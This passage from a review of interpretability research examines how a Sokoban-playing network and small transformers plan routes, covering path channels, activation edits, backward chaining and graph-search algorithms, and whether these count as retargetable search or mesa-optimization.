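Guez and colleagues found that the network solves more levels if it sees the opening position several times before it has to move. Taufeeque and colleagues call these repeats thinking steps. In their copy of the network, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. In levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had none. The extra time seems to prevent hasty moves that make the level unsolvable.

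The network needed more thinking steps on levels with longer solutions, but the number of positions an A* search examines did not predict how many it needed. A network that works on all squares in parallel would show this pattern.

The agent also sometimes gains time to compute by walking in a circle before it touches a box, although every step lowers its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on levels of medium difficulty, most of them beginning within the first five moves. The cycles could be mistakes, so the researchers looked for signs that they serve a purpose.

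The researchers first measured the network's plan, using a probe described below. At the start of a cycle, the plan matched the agent's later moves with an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments without a cycle. (F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.

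Finally, they trained new copies that could stand still, with a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1 for each step spent standing still. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent waiting stayed about the same. An accidental habit of walking in circles would not vary with the penalty in this way.

Like other evidence of growing computation, these results count against a cached policy but not against a network that uses heuristics to improve a single plan step by step.

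### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". The smallest probes took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, so they had 160 weights.

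These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the level. Letting probes also read the eight neighbouring squares greatly improved those trained on the picture but barely improved those trained on the activations. The network had apparently already gathered the relevant information onto each square. Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes, and their box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance on levels hard enough that a greedy player fails.

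When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the grid, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Over five thinking steps, or 15 runs through the layers, the arrows matched the agent's eventual moves increasingly well. In selected examples, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The agent sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked, or changed its planned target for a box. It also formed plans in levels with extra boxes and targets and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared partway through. These examples, which the researchers picked by eye, suggest that the network replans but don't show how often.

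In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained copy of the network and the research question, but withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues and disabled web access. The agents' reports recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings on average. They did better on findings about probes than on those about interventions or how plans form, and they missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. The 2025 paper may have been in the training data of the agents' underlying models, though other systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings. Chung also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The results suggest that the plan is easy to find in the activations, while the process that builds it is harder to detect with probes.

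To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to one square at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. With vectors from untrained probes, it did so in 28% to 34% of cases for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

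The edit marked only one square of the longer route, so the network had to work out the rest. This is better evidence of planning than an edit that forces a single move would provide. But these levels had only two successful routes, and an agent that abandoned one had little choice but to take the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change individual pushes in ordinary hard levels. To make a square read "up", for example, they changed its activations h to

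h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p),

where p is the probe's vector for "up" and α is the strength they wanted. This is the smallest change that raises the reading to α. With α = 30, a square that reads 4 moves by exactly enough to read 30, and a square that already reads 35 stays as it is. They also set the readings for the other directions to zero. The network made the requested push in 49.3% of cases. It often refused pushes that would obviously trap the box, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, and this was 82.5%.

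When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan. A network that was only executing a stored route would have no better plan to return to. The researchers suggest the agent may also have gone back because they had edited only one square and left contradictory information on the others.

### How a route forms

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and three colleagues then inspected each of the network's 96 channels and could describe 75 of them. In 59, which they call path channels, the activations mark future movements directly. For instance, a high activation on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will later push a box right from that square. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover ten to fifty moves ahead, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different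 directions at different times. Eight other channels mainly mark where the targets are.

The researchers then read the weights that connect these channels. Suppose a box stands on open floor and its target is two squares to the right and two squares down, so the box can go right and then down, or down and then right. The network builds a route as follows.

- **Starting.** Some weights respond to the colours of boxes and targets in the picture. They activate path channels on and around the box, in directions leading away from it, and on squares next to the target, in directions leading towards it.
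- **Extending.** Other weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, copy activation to a neighbouring square. In a "box right" channel, activation spreads one square to the right, because that is where a push to the right would put the box. A matching set of weights spreads it in reverse from the target. Weaker weights pass activation from one direction's channels to another's, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.
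- **Stopping.** Walls and targets add negative numbers to the path channels, which keeps a route from running through a wall or past its target.
- **Pruning.** The extension weights also spread negative numbers. When a route runs into a wall, the negative number there travels back along the route and weakens it.
- **Competing.** At any one square, the channels for different directions over the next ten or so moves reduce each other's activations. The strongest direction suppresses the rest.

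In a level like the one with the open floor, both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of moves. When the researchers deleted the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

The researchers watched the network prune a bad route in a 20 × 20 level. The route growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, since the weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The negative activation from this second wall spread back until the other branch at the junction took over and joined the route growing from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned straight through the wall.

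The researchers repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when a planned route had collapsed beside a square with a negative number. It preserved the route in 85.1% of cases for the channels that cover distant moves, but in only 48.9% for the channels that cover the next few moves. They note that negative numbers in the near-term channels also come from competition between directions, so the intervention is a less clean test of pruning there.

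Growing a route from both ends saves time. In the 20 × 20 level, activation had spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target after four moves. This also helps explain the effect of thinking steps, since a long route needs more runs through the layers before its two halves meet.

### Ablations, edits and a larger level

The researchers tested whether path channels matter more than others by erasing the values a group of channels had stored earlier and letting the network recompute them from the picture. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut it by 41.3%. The network seems to depend on carrying its plan from move to move, though it can rebuild part of the plan from the picture.

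The researchers also edited activations at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent choose a different move, and measured how often the edits succeeded for at least one alternative move.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next move on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
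| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe, from the earlier study | 82.5% |
| Agent probe, from the earlier study | 20.7% |

The next-move channels have the highest scores, but these scores are the least informative about planning. The channels feed the output almost directly, so editing them is close to overwriting the answer. Results for the box path channels are more informative, and there the improvement over the older probe was small and within measurement error. The improvement for agent movement was much larger, which the researchers attribute to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

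The strongest support for the account comes from levels larger than any in training. The network's usual output stage accepts only 10 × 10 grids, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a readout of 135 weights, which chose the same move as the original stage 77.9% of the time on medium levels. With this readout, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. It also solved a zigzag corridor on grids up to 15 × 15, but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had.

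The path channels revealed the reason. On large grids the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, before its two ends could meet. The researchers took the weights that update and maintain all the numbers the network carries from one run to the next, not only those in the path channels, and multiplied them by 1.2. The plan then survived over longer distances. The network solved the zigzag on grids up to 25 × 25, and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the junction. (The paper's main text gives the factor for this level as 1.4, but its appendix reports 1.2 and shows that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop.)

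A network that had only memorised routes would be unlikely to gain this ability from one multiplication. The researchers also tried other rescalings, including one of only the path channels' weights, but these worked less well, so the success involved some trial and error as well as understanding. Even with this repair, the plan fades again on still larger levels.

The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. Four more copies of the network developed path channels and extension weights, and most of them showed the same competition between directions. In the original copy, the competition was present after 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

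### The parts of a search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They found no probe that could read off a plan's value, no sign of several plans at once, and no link between thinking time and the work of A*. They said the rest of their evidence fit both search and a network that refines one plan using heuristics. The later paper resolves much of this doubt, but more for some parts of a search than for others.

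The evidence for a transition model is good for the movement of a single box but much weaker for the changing state of the whole level. The extension weights encode where a push moves a box, and the negative numbers at walls rule out impossible moves. But a push also moves the agent and can put the box in the way of other boxes. The researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does to walk less.

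The network also has candidates, since two routes for the same box can be active at once. The earlier probe assigned one direction to each square, which may be why it never showed two routes competing at the same square. The candidates are parts of routes rather than complete plans for all four boxes, but the 2024 definition allows partial plans.

The evaluation is harder to classify. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* treats the strength of a route's activation as similar to a value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the strongest route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it "sort of a value function" in their conference slides on the same work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. Unlike the training reward, which penalises every step, the activation does not fall as a route gets longer. The network normally prefers short routes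 only because they connect first.

The researchers started the network with two half-built routes already in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The network can therefore distinguish a blocked route from an open one, but it chooses between open routes by timing and signal strength, not length.

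Selection is the clearest part, since deleting the weights that make directions compete left both routes active. The competition is biased, though. In one level with two equally good routes, the network went down first because its "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than its "right" channels. The researchers also report that moving the agent one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

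*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 experiments, had already used the term, based on the pacing and the thinking steps, but the later evidence supports it much better. The network builds competing routes, drops those that fail and keeps one that works, which meets Sourbut's requirement that a search weigh proposals against each other. Like the dead-end filling network, it does this by repeating a few local rules, but the dead-end filling network never has two open routes to choose between.

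Among the rival mechanisms, a cached policy is very unlikely, because the network handles new layouts and larger grids, and researchers could redirect its plans. Successor features learned for fixed layouts would also fail, since each level has a different layout. A goal-conditioned policy that never compares plans could not easily explain what happened when the researchers deleted the competing weights. Heuristics that work over many steps are harder to rule out, because the network's rules for avoiding traps and switching between boxes remain unexplained, and some of its choices look like heuristics. The network most likely searches over routes for individual boxes and uses heuristics for much of the rest.

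### Editing the target

The targets' positions vary between levels, and the network easily handles new positions and levels with more than four targets. In this sense it accepts many goals, but the task is always to put boxes on targets. Each new goal also comes from the input picture, so success on new levels doesn't show that an experimenter could change the goal by changing the network's internal state.

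Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to testing this in 2024. They trained a probe to predict the agent's next target and edited the activations to change the probe's prediction. The agent's behaviour changed accordingly in 4.6% of cases on average, and in 13.2% when they counted the best of several alternatives. The probe was also less accurate than the others, with an F1 score of 54%.

This is weak evidence against a retargetable goal. The network sees the real targets again on every run through its layers, so its computation would tend to undo an edit to its memory. The probe also read a choice among targets, which may result from the network's selection of routes rather than influence it. In that case, editing the choice would not change the routes. The Craftax agent's goals resisted the same kind of edit, but there was no comparable map of its plans to show what the edit had missed.

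The path channels suggest a better experiment, which none of these researchers appears to have run. It would use a level with a real target at square A and an empty square B that a box can reach. Without changing the picture, the experimenter would remove A's signal from the eight target channels and write the same signal at B. They would also move the signal that starts routes backward from the target, because it comes straight from the picture and would otherwise keep drawing routes to A. They would repeat both edits on every run through the layers.

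If the target is a separate input to the search, the edit should make routes start growing backward from B, and a box should end up there. The edit's success rate could be compared with how often a box reaches B when the target is drawn there in the picture, and with how often one does after a random edit of the same size. If a box reached B in 70% of levels with the drawn target, 0% with the random edit, and 56% with the targeted edit, the network would have kept 80% of its ability to get a box to B.

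Putting B in a corner would make the test harder. Pushing a box into a corner is normally a mistake, and the network's avoidance of such pushes was one of the obstacles to editing its plans. If its rules for avoiding traps use the edited signal, it should push the box in. If they check the picture for a real target, it should build a route to B but stop before the last push. The outcome would show whether the heuristics change along with the goal, which Shah doubted about A*.

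Even success in the corner would show only that the network can send boxes to any square. The extension weights contain nothing about targets, so they might also work for a goal such as walking to an empty square, and the network already uses similar weights to find paths from the agent to the boxes. A goal such as arranging the boxes in a straight line would need a different representation, because no single square satisfies it and a route would have no square to grow back from.

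## Transformers that find paths on a map given in the prompt

Some of the Sokoban network's rules remain unexplained, partly because nobody knows a simple way to play the game well. Finding a path on a small map is much easier, and textbooks describe several methods. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on prompts that give a map's connections, a start and a goal, and ask for the route or its next step. With these problems, researchers can compute the right answer, choose the difficulty, and check the activations against a short list of likely algorithms. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend graph navigation for these reasons in their paper *Position*, which calls for more research on the algorithms language models learn.

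Each prompt contains a new map, so the model cannot pass by memorising routes, though it might still find a path with heuristics. One model described below trained on 150,000 trees, while its researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees of the same size.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that finds the path from root to goal in trees with 16 nodes, where each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the connections, then the goal, then the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children). The model has 1.2 million parameters and six layers with one attention head each. It gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

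Suppose node 7 is the root, node 9 is the goal, and the correct path is 7 → 3 → 12 → 5 → 9. Another branch runs 7 → 1 → 14 → 6 → 2. At the root, the model has to choose between 3 and 1, and it can't use length to decide because the two branches are equally long.

The first layer copies the start of each connection onto its end, so the position holding 9 in "5 → 9" also contains 5. The same layer copies the goal to the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Each later layer finds the connection that ends in the node the previous layer copied there, and copies in the node at its start.

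| Layer | Connection found | Chain stored at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9 |
| 2 | 5 → 9 | 5, 9 |
| 3 | 12 → 5 | 12, 5, 9 |
| 4 | 3 → 12 | 3, 12, 5, 9 |
| 5 | 7 → 3 | 7, 3, 12, 5, 9 |

The chain has reached the root, so the sixth layer does not need to climb further, and the model answers 3. The model then repeats the whole procedure to choose the next node. Brinkmann and colleagues call this procedure backward chaining.

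They tested this explanation by swapping parts of the computation between trees. If the head in layer 4 only records the node three levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. These swaps preserved nearly all of the model's performance on paths of up to five steps, the most that five climbing layers can cover.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions with no other remaining use, such as commas, and usually picks the starting nodes before processing the goal. If the last position holds B → C → G and a comma holds A → E → B, a late layer can join them at B. A linear probe recovered the stored partial paths with an F1 score of 93%. Replacing the activations at these positions had no effect for paths of up to four steps, very little at five,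 and a large effect beyond that.

The last two layers also apply a heuristic, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. A leaf that is not the goal is always a dead end, so the heuristic helps the model guess when the goal is too far away. An experimenter could not tell from accuracy alone which answers came from climbing and which from this guess.

Backward chaining accepts any leaf as a goal and returns a route, so it qualifies as a retargetable search under Wentworth's definition. It is not a search in Sourbut's narrower sense, because each node in a tree has only one parent and the model never has to choose between paths as it works back from the goal. In the example, it never needs to examine the branch through node 1.

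### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, studied directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents. The model receives the graph, a start and a goal, and must output the next node on a path between them. Working backward from the goal can therefore lead to several nodes, most of which may be unreachable from the start.

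They measure difficulty by the look-ahead a problem requires:

L = min(length of the path to the goal, length of the longest wrong branch).

If the goal is eight steps away but every wrong branch ends after three, L is 3, because the model can rule out each wrong branch when it ends.

Random graphs usually need a look-ahead of only one or two steps, and a model trained on them did badly on harder problems, including some of a kind it had occasionally seen in training. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated graphs in which every look-ahead was equally common, and added connections so that simple shortcuts would fail. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 nodes, was nearly perfect on all three kinds of test graph.

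To find the model's algorithm, they altered its attention links one at a time and kept those that affected the answer. They then tested which nodes in the prompt each remaining link depended on. The algorithm they found resembles the method that doubles the distance covered in each round. The model stores a set of other nodes reachable from each node, and each layer merges sets. On a chain from node 1 to node 9, the sets can grow as follows.

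| After layer | Furthest reach | Set stored for node 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | 2 |
| 2 | 2 steps | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 4 steps | 2 to 5 |
| 4 | 8 steps | 2 to 9 |

At this rate, six layers would reach 32 steps, compared with five steps for backward chaining alone. No training graph required more than 20 steps.

The method found path merging in almost all the examples it examined from the trained models, but not in a model with random weights. The trained models did not always merge the largest sets available, because they had more layers than they needed and nothing in training rewarded faster growth. This explains why a model trained on look-aheads of up to 12 also managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer. With perfect doubling, it should have generalised much better. Saparov and colleagues say the models may also use other algorithms or heuristics alongside merging on some examples.

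For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of an eight-layer model from different random starting weights, on 236 million examples each. As the graphs grew, the share of copies that learned the task fell, almost to zero at the largest sizes. With graphs kept at 31 nodes, making the models larger did not reliably reduce the amount of training required. Models had the same difficulty when sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" replaced the connections. These models can represent the algorithm, so their failures show that ordinary training often does not find it. The researchers suggest that much larger models, or training that starts with easier problems, might do better.

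### The star graph

In another case, a model never learned an easy algorithm. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) used a star-shaped map, in which several separate arms lead out from a central start. The model must list the nodes from the start to a goal at the end of one arm. The easy algorithm is to walk back from the goal, which never involves a choice.

Transformers trained on 200,000 such graphs fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than picking an arm at random, which is right about one time in five when there are five arms. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs and differed only in the node labels and the order of the connections. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, failed in the same way.

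Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher-forcing, the usual method of training language models, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding ones. Once the model sees the first node of the correct arm, it can find every later node by looking up the one connection that leads onward. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer. Only the first node requires look-ahead, and the model has to learn to predict it without help from the later nodes. If each of five backward steps could be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and a combination with one wrong operation does no better than a random guess.

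When the researchers put a model on a wrong arm, it followed that arm to the end nearly every time. Models trained to write the path in reverse learned the task. Some models that had to predict the whole path without seeing any of it also learned the task, but only on easier graphs. In that experiment, predictions became accurate first for the nodes nearest the goal, as one would expect if the model was learning to work backwards.

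Next-token accuracy would make the failed models look competent. On a map with five arms of four nodes each, a model that guesses the first node and looks up the other three predicts 80% of the nodes correctly but finds the right path only 20% of the time. A test for search should therefore score the choices that need look-ahead separately.

It is uncertain how far this result generalises. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) treats the teacher-forcing explanation as a hypothesis and its extension to more complex planning tasks as a conjecture. Brinkmann and colleagues' model was also trained by teacher-forcing, yet it learned to look ahead, possibly because its trees had forks all along the path. Looking up the next connection is not enough at a fork. Forks near the goal need only a little look-ahead, so the model could have learned the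 first steps of the climb from them before the harder ones, whereas a star requires all the look-ahead at a single choice.

Saparov and colleagues also trained a model on stars with varying numbers and lengths of arms. They asked only for the first node, which made the Clever Hans cheat impossible. This model did reasonably well even on their balanced graphs. It was trained on far more examples than Bachmann and Nagarajan's models, and the short arms may have given it easier problems to learn first. Both cases suggest that the range of difficulty in training matters as well as the training objective.

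### Decoding and editing the maze

The models so far receive abstract graphs. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) instead gave small transformers mazes, written as lists of connected squares. In each layer, they trained linear probes to predict every wall from the activations at a single token, the marker that opens the path. The probes recovered most of the maze and, in the better model, worked best at the second of 12 layers. Their average accuracy somewhat overstates how well they did, because the outer walls are always present and a probe for one of them can be right by always predicting a wall.

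Reaching the target was a poor measure of whether this model had planned a legal route. On 6 × 6 mazes, it reached the target 99.2% of the time but did so without crossing walls only 84.0% of the time. A smaller model was trained only on mazes without forks, where the only real decision is which way to start. It chose the first step correctly in 71.5% of these mazes and later steps correctly in 97.3%. The star-graph models had an even larger gap between first-step and later-step accuracy.

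Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that the map became easier to decode at about the same times in training as performance improved. They also found that some models performed well even though probes could not decode a map from them. These results do not show whether the models use the map.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) went on to edit the map in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer gather the two ends of each connection onto the semicolon that follows it in the prompt. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, few of which are active at once. Terry has one feature for each possible connection, while Stan combines such a feature with a general one for semicolons. This would explain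 why earlier attempts to edit the map along a single probe direction had failed.

They added a connection by switching on its feature at every semicolon and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They left the prompt unchanged and checked whether the model's route suited the altered maze. Adding worked more often than removing. In Stan, adding worked in 35% of cases, and removing never worked because Stan, even before the edit, could not solve mazes with more connections than the training mazes had. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection added to its activations, but it failed when the same longer list of connections appeared in the prompt. Its difficulty with longer prompts therefore seems to lie partly in reading the map rather than in finding a route on it.

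These edits are close to the test that separates search from successor features, which changes the transitions and keeps the goal fixed. They show that the later layers use the map as a transition model. They also give some evidence about choosing between routes. The mazes had no loops, so an extra connection can change the best route only by opening a shortcut, and the old route stays open. Whenever the model took the shortcut, it selected one open route over another, a choice its training had never required. It could have done this with a search that finds shorter routes first, or with a heuristic such as heading for squares near the target.

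### Writing the search out

A model can also work its way up a tree by writing out each step over many forward passes, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' model does this inside its layers. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a one-layer transformer learns to write the path from the goal up to the root, detect when it has reached the root, and then write the same path in reverse.

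On general graphs, the written steps must include wrong turns. Depth-first search follows one branch until it ends, then goes back to the last node with an untried connection and follows that. Suppose node 1 leads to 2 and 3, node 2 leads only to a dead end at 4, and node 3 leads to the goal, 5. A model that tries 2 first would write 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, 3, 5. To choose each step, the model needs only the current node's connections and the nodes it has already visited.

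In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that two layers are enough for this. The first layer copies each token's predecessor onto it, which joins the two ends of every connection, much as the first layers do in the tree and maze models. The second finds an untried connection or goes back. They measure a layer's size as the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision. On graphs with N nodes and many connections, the size of a one-layer model must grow at least as fast as N², while two layers need only about N log N.

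Extra layers let the model look ahead before it chooses a branch. Ma and Sojoudi's construction with k ≥ 3 layers looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. They caution that this lookahead does not guarantee a shorter search in the worst case.

They also prove that the two-layer model can learn depth-first search by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, and apply it to unseen graphs. The training curriculum must treat all labellings of the nodes alike. For look-ahead, they prove only that suitable weights exist.

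Saparov and colleagues had earlier tried to teach small transformers to continue a written depth-first search. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tested, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation. The proof is consistent with these results because it shows that training succeeds on carefully chosen data and leaves open how efficient training is under other conditions.

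### How the tests fare when the algorithm is known

These algorithms let us predict the results of the tests for retargetable search. The table combines measured results with these predictions, and it covers backward chaining only within its five-step range.

| Test | Backward chaining | Path merging | Two-layer written depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new goal change the next step? | Yes, if it lies on another branch | Yes, if it lies on another branch | Usually not |
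| Does it work on unseen maps? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What grows with distance? | Layers, one per step | Layers, one per doubling at best | Length of the text |
| Can a probe read the route before the first step? | Yes | Mostly sets of reachable nodes | No |
| Does it consider alternatives? | No | Checks which branch can reach the goal | Tries branches in turn |

Backward chaining does best on the first four tests even though it never considers alternative plans. The tests would therefore detect retargetability in Wentworth's sense but could not show that the model compares plans. A better test would use maps with several routes of different lengths and reward only the shortest. Saparov and colleagues accepted any node on any path to the goal, so their model only had to learn whether a branch reaches the goal, not how many steps it takes.

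The written depth-first search has the opposite problem, because in its simplest form it uses the goal only to know when to stop. If an experimenter changed the goal from 5 to 4 in the small graph above, the model would still begin with 1, 2. Scoring only the next step would make the edit look like a failure, although the finished search would reach the new goal. A probe for the route would also fail, since the model has not yet found one. For models that reason in text, the tests have to cover the whole output.

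Path merging resembles both search and successor features. A set of reachable nodes is a kind of forecast, and the model can answer for a new goal by looking it up in the sets. However, the model builds new sets from each prompt, so if an experimenter changes a connection in its map before the merging begins, it should adapt, as the maze models sometimes did.

Testing for search is harder in a pretrained language model. Saparov and colleagues could design training graphs that made shortcuts useless, but nobody can do this for a model that has already trained on a large part of the internet. Such a model may use a shortcut on familiar kinds of map and something closer to search on others. In a case study of graph navigation, Eberle and colleagues test candidate algorithms against attention patterns and hidden states. The candidates include breadth-first search, depth-first search and amortised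 inference, in which a model compresses frequently used procedures into a direct mapping from problem to answer. Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether language models climb trees as their model does, partly because their prompts, unlike ordinary text, used separate tokens for the start and end of a connection.

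## Transformers that find paths on a map stored in their weights

A transformer can also learn a map during training and then receive only a start and a goal in the prompt. Researchers train it on one fixed graph, leave out some pairs of start and goal, and later ask for routes between those pairs. Correct routes may not come from retargetable search, even though the network never saw those pairs in training. The map never changes, so training can store the answers to many questions about it in advance, as it does with successor features.

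### Two stored tables

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, trained small transformers on routes through directed graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. They first described an ideal procedure that uses two tables. The adjacency table A has a 1 where a link leads from node i to node k. The reachability table R has a 1 where node k can reach the goal t. At each step, the procedure picks any node k for which

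A(i, k) = 1 and R(t, k) = 1.

It never enters a dead end, and it never looks further than the next node.

In a simplified one-layer transformer, they showed that training tends to produce approximate versions of both tables. The score for each possible next node is

score(k) = W_M(current node, k) + W_V(goal, k),

where W_M is a learned version of A and W_V a learned version of R. Full one-layer models behaved similarly. On the smaller graphs, nearly all their attention went to the goal token, and their weights closely matched the real links. Extra layers helped only slightly, if at all.

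The learned version of R is incomplete because it links node k to goal t only if some training route to t passed through k after the route's starting point. Suppose the training routes include 1 → 2 → 3 and 3 → 4 → 5, and the prompt asks for a route from 1 to 5. The only link from 1 leads to 2, but R records only 4 and 5 as leading to 5. No node scores high in both tables, so the model may move to 2 even though R doesn't record it as leading to 5, or output a node that isn't linked to 1.

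A search would solve this easily using only the four links. The transformers usually did much worse on pairs that required joining several training routes, even with six layers. Wang and colleagues explain that next-token training rewards a model for matching the routes it has seen, so inferring an unseen connection would raise its training loss. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs that require more joining.

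### Choosing the next node by comparing vectors

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, found that a model can store a graded distance instead of a yes or no. They trained it on routes through one directed graph without cycles, then reduced it to a single attention layer. This layer attended mainly to the goal and the current node, so they tried a simple rule:

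v = v_goal + v_current, and the next node is the one whose embedding has the largest inner product with v.

The attention layer computes v_goal and v_current from the two nodes' embeddings (the vectors that represent their tokens). The rule was 99.8% accurate on 500 held-out pairs, compared with 99.6% for the full model. The rule and the model gave identical routes for more than 75% of a larger set of pairs. The inner product between a goal's vector and another node's embedding tended to fall as the routes between them got longer.

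A ring road with six towns, numbered in order, shows how this can work. Suppose training has placed the towns at the corners of a hexagon:

1 (1, 0), 2 (0.5, 0.87), 3 (−0.5, 0.87), 4 (−1, 0), 5 (−0.5, −0.87), 6 (0.5, −0.87).

A traveller in town 1 wants to reach town 3 and can go to town 2 or town 6. The inner product with town 3's vector is 0.5 for town 2 and −1 for town 6, so the traveller goes to town 2. Khona and colleagues' rule adds the vectors for towns 1 and 3, which gives (0.5, 0.87), exactly the position of town 2. Both calculations choose the next town without tracing any roads beyond it.

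These coordinates come from the graph's spectrum, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a matrix that describes its links. The matrix is usually the Laplacian, which has each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. Its eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change slowly along the links, so nearby nodes get similar coordinates. The successor forecasts M for a random walk on the ring have the same eigenvectors, so the hexagon is a compressed version of those forecasts.

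Khona and colleagues' model also tended to produce short routes, although each training route was a random choice among the possible ones. This tendency follows from the inner products, so it does not show that the model compares route lengths.

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) found a related geometry in models that learned to output shortest paths. These models received each map in the prompt, with at most 10 nodes, and were tested on new maps. A two-layer model reached 99.42% accuracy. Its first layer gave each link a vector, and the distances between these vectors had a 0.92 correlation with distances computed from the spectrum of the line graph, which treats links as nodes and joins any two that share an end. The second layer attended to the links that touch the current node or the goal.

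Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that repeatedly takes the link at the current node closest to any link at the goal. It found the shortest path in 99.32% of cases. This figure may overstate the algorithm's accuracy, because they used more than one eigenvector for graphs that needed it and seem to have chosen the number separately for each graph. Tests of model size gave separate support. The largest maps have 45 links, so they expected models with fewer than 45 numbers per token to fail. A model with 64 learned the task and one with 32 didn't, but the smaller one succeeded when no map had more than 25 links.

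This result weakens the test of rewarding only the shortest of several routes, which seemed promising for models given the map in the prompt. A model can pass by comparing distances in its embedding, without working out any of the routes.

### A ten-step question as one comparison

Distances are particularly useful on the star-shaped maps where Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed. The hard part on these maps is naming the first node of the arm that ends at the goal. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) stored one large star in a model's weights instead of giving it a new star in each prompt. The training examples covered every link in both directions, plus the first node for 75% of the arms. For the remaining arms, the model saw only the individual links.

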